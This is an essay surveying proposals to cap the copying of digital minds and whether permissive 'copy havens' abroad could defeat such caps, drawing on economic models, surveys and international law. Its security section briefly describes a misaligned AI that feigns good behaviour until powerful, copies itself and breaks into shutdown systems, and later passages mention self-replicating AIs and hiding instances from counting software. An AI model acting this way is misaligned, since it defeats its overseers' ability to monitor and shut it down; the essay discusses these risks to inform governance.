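# Copy havens: could permissive countries undermine caps on digital minds?

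## Caps on copying and what a haven is

A digital mind is a computer system that may be conscious or may have interests of its own. Writers on the subject usually mean either an emulation, which is software that reproduces the workings of a human brain in detail, or an advanced AI system with some other design. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and philosophers disagree about whether any current AI system has experiences.

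Anybody who holds the data for either kind could copy it, as with any other software. Some writers therefore think governments will have to regulate copying. The simplest way is a copy cap, a legal limit on how many copies may run at once. A copy haven is a jurisdiction that openly lets people make or run more copies than other countries' caps allow. People disagree about whether a few havens could make the caps pointless.

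A mind file is stored data, such as the numerical weights of a neural network or a brain scan with its memories, from which a computer can start a digital mind. A running instance is a copy that a computer is currently executing. Only running instances can work, argue, vote or suffer, and one file can start any number of them. The host is the person or company whose hardware runs them. A copy cap applies to running instances, so a firm could keep a thousand backups of a mind file without violating the cap.

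### Why copying is unlike birth

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) start from the premise that computers can copy software easily and exactly if hardware is available. A copied mind is adult and trained from the start, whereas a human needs nine months of gestation and perhaps twenty years of care and schooling before earning a living. Builders can keep adding hardware as long as the minds' output pays for it, so the number of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of one lifetime as a human population would in several centuries.

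Training a large AI system is expensive, but running a finished one is comparatively cheap. Participants in the expert survey reported in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) therefore concluded that whoever can afford to create one digital mind will probably be able to run thousands or millions of copies fairly soon afterwards.

This makes it hard to decide what a cap should count. Shulman and Bostrom expect hosts to face economic pressure to erase older minds and start newer editions on the same machines. Under a cap of 10,000 running instances, a host who replaced every instance daily would begin and end 3.65 million lives a year without exceeding the limit. A cap on instances also wouldn't limit how fast they run. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, and they cite the economist Robin Hanson's argument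 that hardware costs would at first rise roughly in proportion to speed. A host allowed one instance might run it a hundred times faster and get much of the work that a hundred instances would do.

It is also unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the old one running in a second place, and Shulman and Bostrom leave the question open. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, however, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one, other things equal. On their view, two copies therefore matter twice as much as one, whether or not they are two persons. A working cap would need to define in law what it counts, and that definition would determine how easily a host could comply with the law's wording while evading its purpose.

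### Five purposes of a cap

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* lists tentative claims that Bostrom and Shulman offer for discussion and say they do not confidently endorse. It gives three reasons for regulating AI reproduction, which are the first three purposes below, but does not propose a numerical cap. The wage argument comes from an earlier paper by Bostrom and Shulman, and the security argument draws on several works.

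1. Votes. If a firm or party can mass-produce minds that reliably support its cause, it can mass-produce a majority. Bostrom and Shulman see a choice between modifying one person, one vote and regulating the creation of such minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, find the same trouble from the other side: if digital beings deserve political representation, a rule of one vote per instance hands most of the power to whichever of them copy themselves fastest. A country could keep its elections intact without any cap by refusing copies the vote, but it would then be governing beings who may have a fair claim to a say. Bostrom and Shulman contemplate a narrower version, in which the law curbs the political power of copies that came from illegal mass-replication even though their moral status equals anyone else's.

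2. The safety net. A universal basic income promises every member of society a payment. Human populations grow slowly, so any conflict between that promise and unlimited reproduction lies in the very long run. Copying brings it into the short run. Suppose a state pays 10 million residents $1,000 a month and somebody starts 90 million more eligible minds. The same budget now yields $100 each. The state could instead exclude copies from the scheme, which again means treating similar beings differently, or could charge whoever makes a copy for its upkeep.

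3. Bad lives. Parents mostly care what becomes of their children. A profit-seeking company or a government that starts a digital mind may not, and Bostrom and Shulman want rules to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be adequately good, whether because of how others treat them or because of how their makers designed them. They do not think consent is a reliable safeguard. One unusually compliant individual could agree to poor conditions, copy itself to meet the demand for compliant workers, and so become an enormous exploited underclass. A number is a crude tool here, since a hundred permitted minds can all be miserable. A cap does limit how many can be miserable at once, and it might leave inspectors with a population small enough to check.

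4. Wages. Take a made-up case in which an instance costs its host $1 an hour in hardware and power and does work that sells for $30. Each extra copy earns the host $29 an hour, so the host makes another, and so do its competitors. Every copy adds to the supply of labour and pushes the price of the work down. The copying stops when the work sells for about what it costs to run one more instance, here $1. Shulman and Bostrom point out that pay at this level may be too low for human beings to live on, and too low for obsolete digital minds as well. The argument assumes that the copies really can replace people in the job and that builders can keep supplying hardware. If chips or electricity become scarce, the cost of an instance rises and the floor under wages rises with it. A cap would stop the process early, much as a quota on taxi licences holds up fares, and its price would be the output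 that the missing copies would have added.

5. Security. A misaligned AI system is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a system that behaves well until it has gained enough power to stop pretending. By the time anyone discovers the deception, it may have made many copies of itself and broken into the systems designed to shut it down. A cap with a register of permitted instances would turn an unregistered copy into a warning sign. Bostrom and Shulman would accept special restrictions on creating such AIs until law enforcement can deal with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a related question that they do not answer: if an AI agent goes rogue and crosses a border, must the country where it arrives hand it over?

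A cap suits some of these purposes better than others. A state can protect votes and the safety net by other means, because it controls its own electoral roll and benefit rules. Wages and security depend on the number of digital minds, but also on what happens abroad, and the share of the world that a cap would have to cover differs by purpose.

### How many digital minds there may be

Most of these worries depend on scale. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, made the most detailed attempt to estimate it in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (January 2026). He counts systems by observable traits and leaves aside whether they are conscious. The traits are stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence, and a system need not have all five. He counts each role a system fills as a separate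 individual, so one model on one cluster of chips holding conversations as a hundred different virtual friends counts as a hundred.

He uses two methods. In the first, he gives each type of product (virtual friends, assistants, employees, robots, characters in simulations and others) a range of dates when it might become viable and a range of adoption rates, then adds up the results. In the second, he takes the world's stock of AI chips, assumes that some fraction of it goes to digital minds, and divides that fraction's computing power by what one mind needs. The last column of the table shows his moderate case for chip growth, with 0.01% of capacity going to digital minds the size of a small language model.

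| Year | By product: sum of medians | By product: sum of means | By product: sum of 97.5th percentiles | By chips: moderate case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 42.5 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2050 | 1.34 billion | 12.1 billion | 91.3 billion | 2.3 billion |

The high column overstates the plausible top of the range because it assumes that every product reaches its upper limit in the same year. The gap between median and mean is more informative. Friends, assistants and game characters make up most of the median total, and their number is limited by how many people want them. Digital employees and researchers mainly affect the mean, because Shiller thinks there is a substantial chance that firms will automate such work without anything resembling a mind. If firms do use minds, there is no comparable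 limit on how many. The wage purpose of caps therefore concerns the least certain part of the forecast.

The chip method is even less precise. In the moderate case for 2050, with the share kept at 0.01%, the total falls from 2.3 billion to about 3 million if each mind needs as much computation as a whole human brain, for which Shiller uses an estimate of 10^15 operations a second. If the chip stock and the share also vary across his full range, the number of such minds in 2050 runs from roughly a thousand to roughly 300 billion. Shiller says that a 95% interval would span several orders of magnitude.

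Shiller notes that, without regulation, some AI systems might reproduce on their own initiative, which could lead to very large numbers. His product model does not capture this, an omission that matters a good deal for caps. His totals cover minds that customers order and are not a forecast of what unrestricted copying would produce.

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and a few professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind by its capacity for subjective experience and told participants to consider only those with a capacity for welfare (for being benefited or harmed) at least roughly equal to a typical human's. The median participant gave a 20% chance that somebody would create such a mind by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. When asked to assume that the first one would be a machine-learning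 system and would arrive by 2040, the median participant estimated that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first, and of a trillion within ten.

Some respondents expected a much longer wait than those medians suggest. Even excluding people who answered "never", the mean time to the billion mark was 89 years. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The difference between groups supports this, since the median for 2040 was 50.5% among researchers on digital minds and 15% among the seven professional forecasters. Together with Shiller's figures, the survey supports treating billions of digital minds by mid-century as a serious possibility, but not as the expected outcome.

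### A copy haven, by example

Suppose a coalition of countries adopts a common cap that lets an accounting firm run 100 instances of a digital accountant. The firm sends the mind file to a data centre in a country outside the coalition that has no cap, and the host there starts 10,000 instances. They prepare tax returns for the firm's customers at home and send them back over the network, and the firm collects the fees. The firm still runs only 100 instances inside the coalition, and the host has broken no law of its own country. Human accountants in the firm's country nonetheless compete with 10,100 digital ones, although the 10,000 abroad cannot vote or draw benefits there.

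This is regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to where the rules are laxer while still serving the same owners or customers. Running the 10,000 instances would take relatively little computing power. At Shiller's brain-sized benchmark, they would need about 10^19 operations a second, less than a thousandth of the AI computing capacity he estimates chipmakers now add each year. At his small-model benchmark, they would need about a millionth of that capacity.

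The same firm might instead stay at home and run 10,000 instances on servers that it hides from the authorities. This is secret hosting, and the coalition's police and courts can act against it once they find the servers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that governments could look for them by monitoring any hardware able to house digital minds, including private computers. Governments might use a digital inspector that has full access, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memory of everything else. Bostrom and Shulman add that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. A host in a haven can openly advertise, publish its prices and sign contracts. The coalition's difficulty there is that its law does not obviously apply.

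The line can blur when a country bans excess copies on paper but never inspects anyone, or when a firm buys work from a haven and labels it as the product of its own 100 instances. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants anticipated the open use of havens. They suggested that companies might outsource the production of digital minds to places with cheaper labour, energy or infrastructure, or move it to sea or into space, where there might be fewer restrictions.

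No country appears to cap running instances today, so hosts everywhere can run as many copies as they can pay for, and there are no copy havens yet. Caviola and Saad wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no government or intergovernmental body had a plan for the possible emergence of digital minds. They noted that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, mentions the subject. Their review does not cover laws passed since. Because there is no cap to observe, claims about how copy havens would behave rest on inference from older havens for money, ships and data, or from a model whose assumptions the reader can inspect.

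## The view that one permissive country defeats a cap

People who hold this view think a copy cap fails unless nearly every country joins. Some claim only that a cap in most countries postpones mass copying, because somebody somewhere will eventually do it. Others claim that a country which allows unlimited copying will outgrow the rest economically, forcing them to repeal their caps or fall under its power. The first claim requires little more than one willing government and one mind file. The second, stronger claim depends on how fast an economy of copies can grow and whom it trades with as it grows.

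### A ban as a delay

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) made a modest version of this claim. He asked what would follow if engineers learned to emulate human brains, creating what he calls uploads, before they learned to write human-level AI. He expected voters to resent cheap competition from machines with strange values, and thought governments might forbid uploading or restrict copying. Without a world government or strong multilateral agreements, he argued, someone would still develop uploads in some country, and a ban would only delay the change. Even under a world government, people might copy in secret.

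One country is enough because only a few minds need to be willing to copy themselves. Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and agrees to make a copy if she believes its life would be worth living. If lawyers earn enough, the copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Pay then falls as in the earlier wage example, though only to the lowest she would accept, and a large share of contract lawyers end up as copies of her. Hanson does not discuss work across borders, but contracts can be sent over a network as easily as tax returns.

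A haven could start with one leaked mind file instead of scanning a brain or training an AI system itself. Hanson warned that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves.

Hanson also thought delay would do harm. Computers would keep getting cheaper while governments held uploading back, so each copy would cost less and run faster when the ban failed. The first few uploads could then take over the labour market before anyone else caught up, and he imagined billions of copies of a few dozen people filling almost every kind of job. The change would come more suddenly, with a greater risk of war and unrest. If politicians felt they had to act, he advised them to tax uploads and copies and give the money to those who lost out.

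Hosts can move abroad to avoid a tax as well as a cap, but a tax gives them less reason to. On the earlier figures, a host earns $29 an hour from each copy. Moving abroad to avoid a tax of $5 an hour saves only that $5, whereas a cap costs the host the full $29 for every copy it forbids.

Hanson doesn't say how long the delay would last, but its length affects whether a cap is worthwhile. Someone who wants thirty years to write voting laws and design a welfare system for digital minds would count a thirty-year delay as a success, even if the cap collapsed afterwards.

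### Why a government would choose to be a haven

The plainest motive for a country to be permissive is money. In *Algorithmic Entities*, the law professor LoPucki (2018) describes the market in company charters, the documents that legally create companies. Hundreds of national and local governments compete to sell charters, and a buyer can choose the law of almost any place, regardless of where the company will operate. LoPucki reports that charter sales brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. Governments that depend on these fees resist reform, and nearly all of them compete by regulating less and offering owners more.

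A haven could sell permission to run copies in much the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small country charges hosts one cent for every hour an instance runs. Ten million instances running all year would bring in $876 million, and a host who earned $29 an hour from each would hardly notice the fee. That revenue would be enormous for a country of a few hundred thousand people but negligible for the United States. LoPucki cites the legal scholar Roberta Romano for a similar point about charters, that their fees matter a great deal to a small state and almost nothing to a national government.

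Large countries care more about investment. In a summary of their 2025 article on AI regulation, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, companies decide whether to comply or evade, and the government decides whether to pursue evaders. Companies can also leave the market if the rules cost them too much. Because countries compete for AI entrepreneurs and investment, companies can play one government off against another. The scholars interpret the American executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several AI safety and transparency requirements, as a bid for investment and possibly an invitation for companies to move.

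They illustrate the model with cases and do not measure how many companies have moved, so how strongly permissive rules attract companies remains unknown. They expect countries to cooperate selectively but to guard their independence over matters such as computing infrastructure, which a copy cap would have to regulate. If they are right, the permissive country may well be one of the world's largest economies.

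### Companies that copy themselves abroad

The cases so far involve a human owner who sends the work abroad, but LoPucki worries about companies that could move themselves abroad. He calls them algorithmic entities, meaning companies or other legal persons that software controls without any human involvement. The law professor Shawn Bayern worked out how to create one under American law. Somebody sets up two limited liability companies, writes operating agreements that put a program in charge of each, makes each company a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company still has one member, as the statutes require, and no human owns or runs either. LoPucki doubts part of Bayern's reading of the statutes but thinks this construction works. LoPucki also formed a Delaware corporation that had another company as its manager and no board of directors, and the state granted the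 charter.

A company run by an algorithm could leave a country very quickly by registering a new company abroad, copying its software to a server there, and dissolving the old company. This may put it beyond the first country's legal reach. LoPucki found that Delaware would register a company within an hour for $1,000, and that Arizona charged $50 for ordinary service. A human who runs a company has to emigrate to get the same protection. An algorithmic entity could also keep copies in three countries, so a court that closed one would not affect the others.

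LoPucki gives an example in which ten jurisdictions each have a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. A company with a copy in each would keep one copy on average. If the ten decisions are independent, there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that the company loses every copy. If the ten decide together, as treaty partners might, that chance rises towards 90%. Spreading copies therefore protects a company better when governments legislate separately.

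A cap on running instances would be harder to escape than company law. A company can change which company law applies to it by registering elsewhere, but its instances still need machines, and those machines are in some country. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize assets that stay within its borders and can use that power to regulate their owner. A company made of digital minds would have to find hosts in a haven before it dissolved at home. A copy cap would also try to regulate the software directly, and LoPucki assumes, without argument, that governments will fail to do this.

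The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, doubts that countries will harmonise their company law enough to close the gap, and thinks even a common standard unlikely. Arbel (2026) proposes a kind of company that AIs run and humans own, so that an AI's actions can be legally traced to a human owner. This would help in countries that required it, but a haven could keep chartering companies without owners.

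### How fast a haven could outgrow the rest

A government may also permit copying because it fears that a rival will do so first. It might drop its own cap even if it would prefer that every country kept one. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) gives reasons for that fear.

A superorganism, in Shulman's sense, is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. This willingness would give it an economic advantage. People get tired, bored and distracted, but an employer could save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward to free the hardware for a fresh one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Employers could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different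 methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the others. Members of a superorganism would consent to this treatment, while emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape it.

A country could forbid these practices, but Shulman thinks it would fall far behind countries that allowed them. Using growth models by Hanson, he supposes that an economy of emulations might double in size within weeks. At that pace, a major productivity advantage could soon give one country most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might abandon their rules to avoid this. If they did not, the leader might spread its values as it grew, by force if necessary. Shulman makes an exception for a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a single decision-making authority over the whole world, which could control the competition.

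Suppose the haven starts with 1% of the coalition's output, and that its output doubles every month while the coalition's doubles every year. To catch up, the haven needs log2(100), or about 6.64, more doublings than the coalition. It gains 11/12 of a doubling on the coalition each month, so catching up takes 6.64 ÷ (11/12), or a little over seven months. If these growth rates continue, the haven produces about 20 times as much as the coalition a year after the start.

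The general formula for the number of months is:

log2(1/s) ÷ (1/h − 1/c)

Here s is the haven's starting output as a share of the coalition's, and h and c are the numbers of months the haven and the coalition take to double their output. The table varies all three.

| Haven's output doubles every | Starts at 1%, coalition doubles yearly | Starts at 0.01%, coalition doubles yearly | Starts at 1%, coalition doubles every 24 years |
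|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 3.5 months | 6.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Month | 7.2 months | 14.5 months | 6.7 months |
| 3 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 6 months | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 3.4 years |
| Year | Never | Never | 6.9 years |

The haven's starting size matters little. A haven that starts a hundred times smaller needs only twice as long to catch up, because the time depends on the logarithm of the gap. The result depends on the difference between the two growth rates. If the haven doubles every six months instead of every month, it takes eleven times as long to catch up, which gives the coalition more than six years to react. If the haven grows only as fast as the coalition, it never catches up.

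Yearly doubling is a generous assumption about the coalition, since no large economy has ever grown nearly that fast. It implies that the digital minds allowed under the cap have already transformed the coalition's economy. The last column assumes the coalition grows by just under 3% a year, which is closer to how fast large economies grow now. Even a haven that took a year to double would overtake a coalition that slow within seven years.

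### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Shulman expects such a large difference in growth because of self-sacrifice. Hanson disputed this reasoning in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He notes that single organisms and small teams often share values closely, while nations and species do so much less, and he suspects that large-scale agreement on values takes a lot of resources to maintain. He also expects a workforce of brief copies of one mind to innovate less, because copies that work on different tasks adapt in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge those adaptations into a single mind. The mind that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

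Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains that Shulman credits to superorganisms. An emulation could agree, before being started, that it would begin with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer cover its costs. Some people would accept such terms without devotion to a larger group.

This weakens Shulman's case for a world under one or a few superorganisms more than it weakens the case about havens. Hanson does not address the claim that a lax country would outgrow a strict one, and Shulman's growth figures come from Hanson's work. If Hanson is right, a haven needs only ordinary copying, enforceable contracts and some minds willing to work for low pay. Its advantage would then come from the number of minds, which a copy cap restricts.

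Shulman's mechanism applies less well to a copy cap. Unless the coalition also restricted deletion, a host inside it with permission to run 100 instances could repeatedly delete and replace them and also get the severalfold gain.

### Growing without the coalition's chips and customers

In the example with monthly doubling, the haven's output grows about 150-fold in a little over seven months. Hanson's 1994 essay lists limits on such growth. Uploads could multiply only as fast as people could arrange loans, build hardware and learn new jobs, and as fast as the economy could absorb the new workers. He thought most learning on the job comes from watching and working with colleagues, and the first uploads would mostly have human colleagues, who work at human speed.

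A small haven would depend on other countries for much of its growth. It might not get enough chips and power, and finding enough customers would be hard too. Suppose the haven at first sells everything it produces to the coalition, where people will spend at most a tenth of their income on it. If its sales start at 1% of that income and double monthly, they reach the ceiling in less than four months. Its exports can then grow only as fast as the coalition's economy, and any further growth has to come from sales inside the haven. The ceiling of a tenth is a guess, but raising it to a fifth would add only about another month of fast growth.

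Most of the buyers inside the haven would be digital minds or their owners. Once competition had pushed the minds' pay down to the cost of running an instance, they would spend almost all of it on computing. A haven that cannot make its own chips must pay for imported ones with exports, which in this model have already reached their ceiling. Owners could lend the money for a while, but they would want to know how it would be repaid.

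A large industrial country that made its own chips and machines could grow without relying on coalition customers, as could a haven that traded with many countries outside the coalition. The growth argument is therefore much stronger for a major power than for a small island with permissive laws. An island could still take a great deal of work from accountants in the coalition, but it is unlikely to overtake the coalition while it depends on coalition customers to pay for its hardware.

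### Three conditions that could stop the competition

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* treats the problem more generally. It defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the spread of farming as a historical example. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased, and most people would probably have rejected the change if given the choice. Assadi imagines a similar future for digital minds, in which those that copy and modify themselves most successfully come to dominate.

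Assadi names three conditions that could prevent this. A world government could ban unwanted practices that give a competitive advantage. Strong multilateral coordination could let separate states avoid them together. A strong defensive advantage could let a country ignore its competitors without losing control of its own affairs. A cap that covered only some countries would depend on the second or third condition.

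Assadi turns this into a lower bound on probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi does not argue for particular numbers. Someone who put the three factors at 90%, 50% and 80% would have to accept at least a 36% chance of an evolutionary future. If they became much more hopeful about coordination and cut the middle factor to 10%, the bound would fall to about 7%. The inequality applies only to people who agree that competition wins whenever all three conditions are missing.

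History offers some evidence that restrictive rules can survive competition. Many countries regulate nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks they would gain economically by relaxing the rules. Very different countries have also adopted similar restrictions on human cloning without a world government forcing them to. Cloning is a weak test, though, since no country stood to outgrow its neighbours by allowing it. Assadi also warns that modern experience may be misleading, because most people now live well above subsistence and can afford costly rules, and technology has recently changed too fast for competition to eliminate them. A haven that doubled its output every month would put far more pressure on other countries to relax their rules.

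Much depends on whether growth speeds up in one country or in many. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. Growth might instead accelerate in many countries at nearly the same time, leaving the balance of power roughly as it was. Even then, the coalition might be able to keep pace only by raising its cap on copies.

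A country can be outgrown without being dominated. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but Assadi points out that its nuclear weapons and its artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. In the example with monthly doubling, the coalition is in North Korea's position after one year. A coalition with nuclear weapons could probably keep its caps at home for some time after that, but not its earlier share of world markets.

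Copies might also make coordination easier. Shulman imagines two distrustful governments that staff a joint inspection team with copies of minds each of them trusts. The team checks for treaty violations, and every member can raise the alarm independently. Its messages are short and public so that nobody can hide secrets in them. The governments regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, which erases anything they have learned that would help in an attack. Each side could then let the other's inspectors in without revealing its defences.

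Assadi describes a programming contest that suggests how hard it would be to trust the software. The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent to expert readers. In 2015 the task was to write a program for checking nuclear disarmament, which had to confirm whether an object was a real warhead without revealing its design. The winning program changed how many bytes of the measurement it compared, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A government could use the same kind of trick to hide running instances from software meant to count them.

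## The view that a coalition can enforce a cap beyond its borders

A haven can license any number of copies, but somebody has to pay for their work. In the accounting example, the coalition contains both the firm that owns the mind file and the people whose tax returns the 10,000 instances prepare. The fees pass through banks that also want customers in the coalition, and the host's chips come from a few manufacturers. People who think a coalition can enforce a cap beyond its borders would put pressure on the owner, customers, banks and chip manufacturers, and would confront the haven's government only if that failed.

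Governments already use this kind of leverage. Foreign banks report on account holders because they want access to American markets, foreign ships accept inspection because they need ports, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Chips may offer even more leverage because few companies make them.

Copying is so profitable that making evasion more expensive won't end it. On the earlier made-up figures, an instance costs $1 an hour to run and does work that sells for $30. If enforcement forces the firm to sell through middlemen who keep 80% of the price, each instance still brings in $6 an hour, six times what it costs. The middlemen would have to keep about 97% before the host had a reason to switch the instance off. Enforcement can still make evasion much rarer, because most accounting firms want to keep their licences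 and bank accounts and will not deal with smugglers at any price.

### People who want copying governed everywhere

Bostrom and Shulman want governments to be able to monitor all hardware that could house digital minds, because they expect so much of moral and practical importance to happen inside it. They say pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking, crimes that governments already pursue across borders. They also warn that a superorganism could spread over several countries and survive anything a single country did, which is a reason for countries to act as a coalition.

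The bioethicist James Hughes took a similar view in a 2006 email debate with Hanson, published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). He thought that limits on the reproduction of uploads would make perfect sense because only existing people have rights, so a limit would not violate the rights of copies that are never made.

Hanson replied with an example about wages. Suppose the hardware for one upload costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage for uploads is $100 a year. An upload named John wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year. Running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year, plus whatever he spends on hiding the computers, and the copies are unlikely to report him. To stop John, governments might have to inspect every computer that could run an upload efficiently.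 They would also have to prevent "free wage zones" abroad. Hanson said this would require global governance, and Hughes agreed.

Hanson doubted that regulation could ever raise uploads' wages to more than ten times the unregulated level. Hughes thought governments should respond to evasion by enforcing the law better, as they do with tax fraud and illegal working conditions. He admitted that he broke the speed limit every day and had received only two tickets in ten years, but argued that cheaper surveillance would let voters decide how strictly they wanted a law enforced. His example suits a cap meant to protect wages, which could still work despite some evasion, just as a speed limit that many drivers break still slows traffic. It fits a cap meant for security much less well, since one undetected copy of a dangerous system might be enough to cause the harm.

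Hanson mentioned estimating how many workers a product must have taken as an alternative to inspecting every computer. A coalition could do this from within its own borders. If the accounting firm has permission for 100 instances and files as many returns as 10,000 could prepare, an auditor has reason to ask who did the work. The firm could reply that it runs its 100 instances very fast, so the auditor would need to examine its computers as well.

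### A draft treaty and what it would do to outsiders

The most detailed plan for governing computing in countries that refuse to cooperate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would not cap the number of copies of an AI. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

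The 2025 draft bans anyone from using more than 10^24 operations to train an AI system, and requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Members must move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities that inspectors can visit.

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover all countries. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their answer is to make staying outside very costly:

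1. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to any country that had not joined. The draft reserves the right to own and operate potentially dangerous AI hardware for members.
2. Members would be encouraged, though not obliged, to help each other find dangerous AI projects in outside countries.
3. If a country went ahead anyway, members could restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
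4. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the hardware. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not annex territory. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters first, and members could still act against it after it left. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for most of these measures, such as UN sanctions on North Korea after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. They say the precedents show that governments can agree to such measures, but do not guarantee that the measures would work. They accept that no government is ready to sign.

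This treaty mainly restricts training AI systems, but a copy cap would restrict running them, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive controls. By Shiller's benchmarks, sixteen H100s, which perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, could run 16 minds that each need as much computation as a human brain, or roughly 12,000 minds the size of a small language model. If the 10,000 digital accountants were that small, they would all fit on a cluster small enough to escape the treaty's monitoring. If each needed as much computation as a brain, the host would need about 10,000 H100s, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre of that size.

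Their case for bombing depends on the claim that a single project anywhere could kill everyone, which would make stopping it self-defence. A copy haven whose digital minds do cheap accounting poses no such threat. Of the five purposes of a cap, only security could come close to justifying force.

### When a state may apply its law abroad

The coalition would first have to decide whom its law covered. In 2006 the International Law Commission, the UN body that helps codify international law, published a survey of the grounds on which a state may claim extraterritorial jurisdiction. It starts from the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French ship had collided with a Turkish one on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and Turkey put a French officer on trial when his ship reached Istanbul. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that the trial did not violate international law. It held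 that a state may not exercise power inside another country without permission, but has wide discretion to apply its own law at home to things that happened abroad.

Since then, lawyers have looked for a connection between the state and the conduct. In the accounting example, five possible connections would each cover different people.

Territory is the strongest ground for jurisdiction, although it works only while the firm or its customers are in the coalition. The coalition can punish the firm for signing the contract and sending the mind file because the firm does both from its own office, inside the coalition. International law also lets a state claim jurisdiction when one element of an offence takes place on its territory, so a prosecutor could argue that the host committed part of the offence in the coalition by delivering tax returns there.

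*Effects.* The state claims jurisdiction over acts committed entirely abroad because they cause substantial harm at home. The coalition could point to its human accountants' lost income. American courts have applied competition law to foreign companies on this basis, and Germany and South Korea have written similar rules into their competition laws. Other countries have objected strongly to some American uses of the doctrine, and its use in criminal law is more recent and more controversial. The argument would fail if the 10,000 instances worked only for the haven's residents.

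Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. This covers the firm and any directors who are citizens, even if the firm moves the copying to a foreign subsidiary. Common-law countries such as the United States tend to use the principle only for very serious crimes. If an emulation of a citizen makes 10,000 copies of herself in the haven, the coalition could claim that every copy is a citizen and must obey the cap. It would then have trouble explaining why the copies could not vote or draw benefits.

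*Protection of the state.* A government may act against foreigners whose conduct abroad threatens its fundamental interests, such as its security. This would probably cover an AI system that copied itself abroad to attack the coalition's power grid, but it would hardly cover one that prepared cheap tax returns there.

Under the universality principle, any state may try certain international crimes, such as genocide, even if it has no connection to the criminal or the victims. The coalition could use this principle only if most countries came to regard excess copying as such a crime. They might do so when a host tortured thousands of stolen copies, because that resembles kidnapping and trafficking, but probably not when a host ran 10,000 copies who worked as accountants and had decent lives.

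Even a valid claim to jurisdiction does not let the coalition send police into the haven. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2023) reports that many federal criminal laws apply to conduct abroad but that prosecutions are relatively few. Investigators need the host country's consent, and usually its help. Older extradition treaties often cover only acts that are crimes in both countries, a rule known as double criminality, and running extra copies is by definition legal in a haven. The coalition could therefore punish few people except those who live in its territory, travel there or keep money there.

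### Italy's ban on surrogacy abroad

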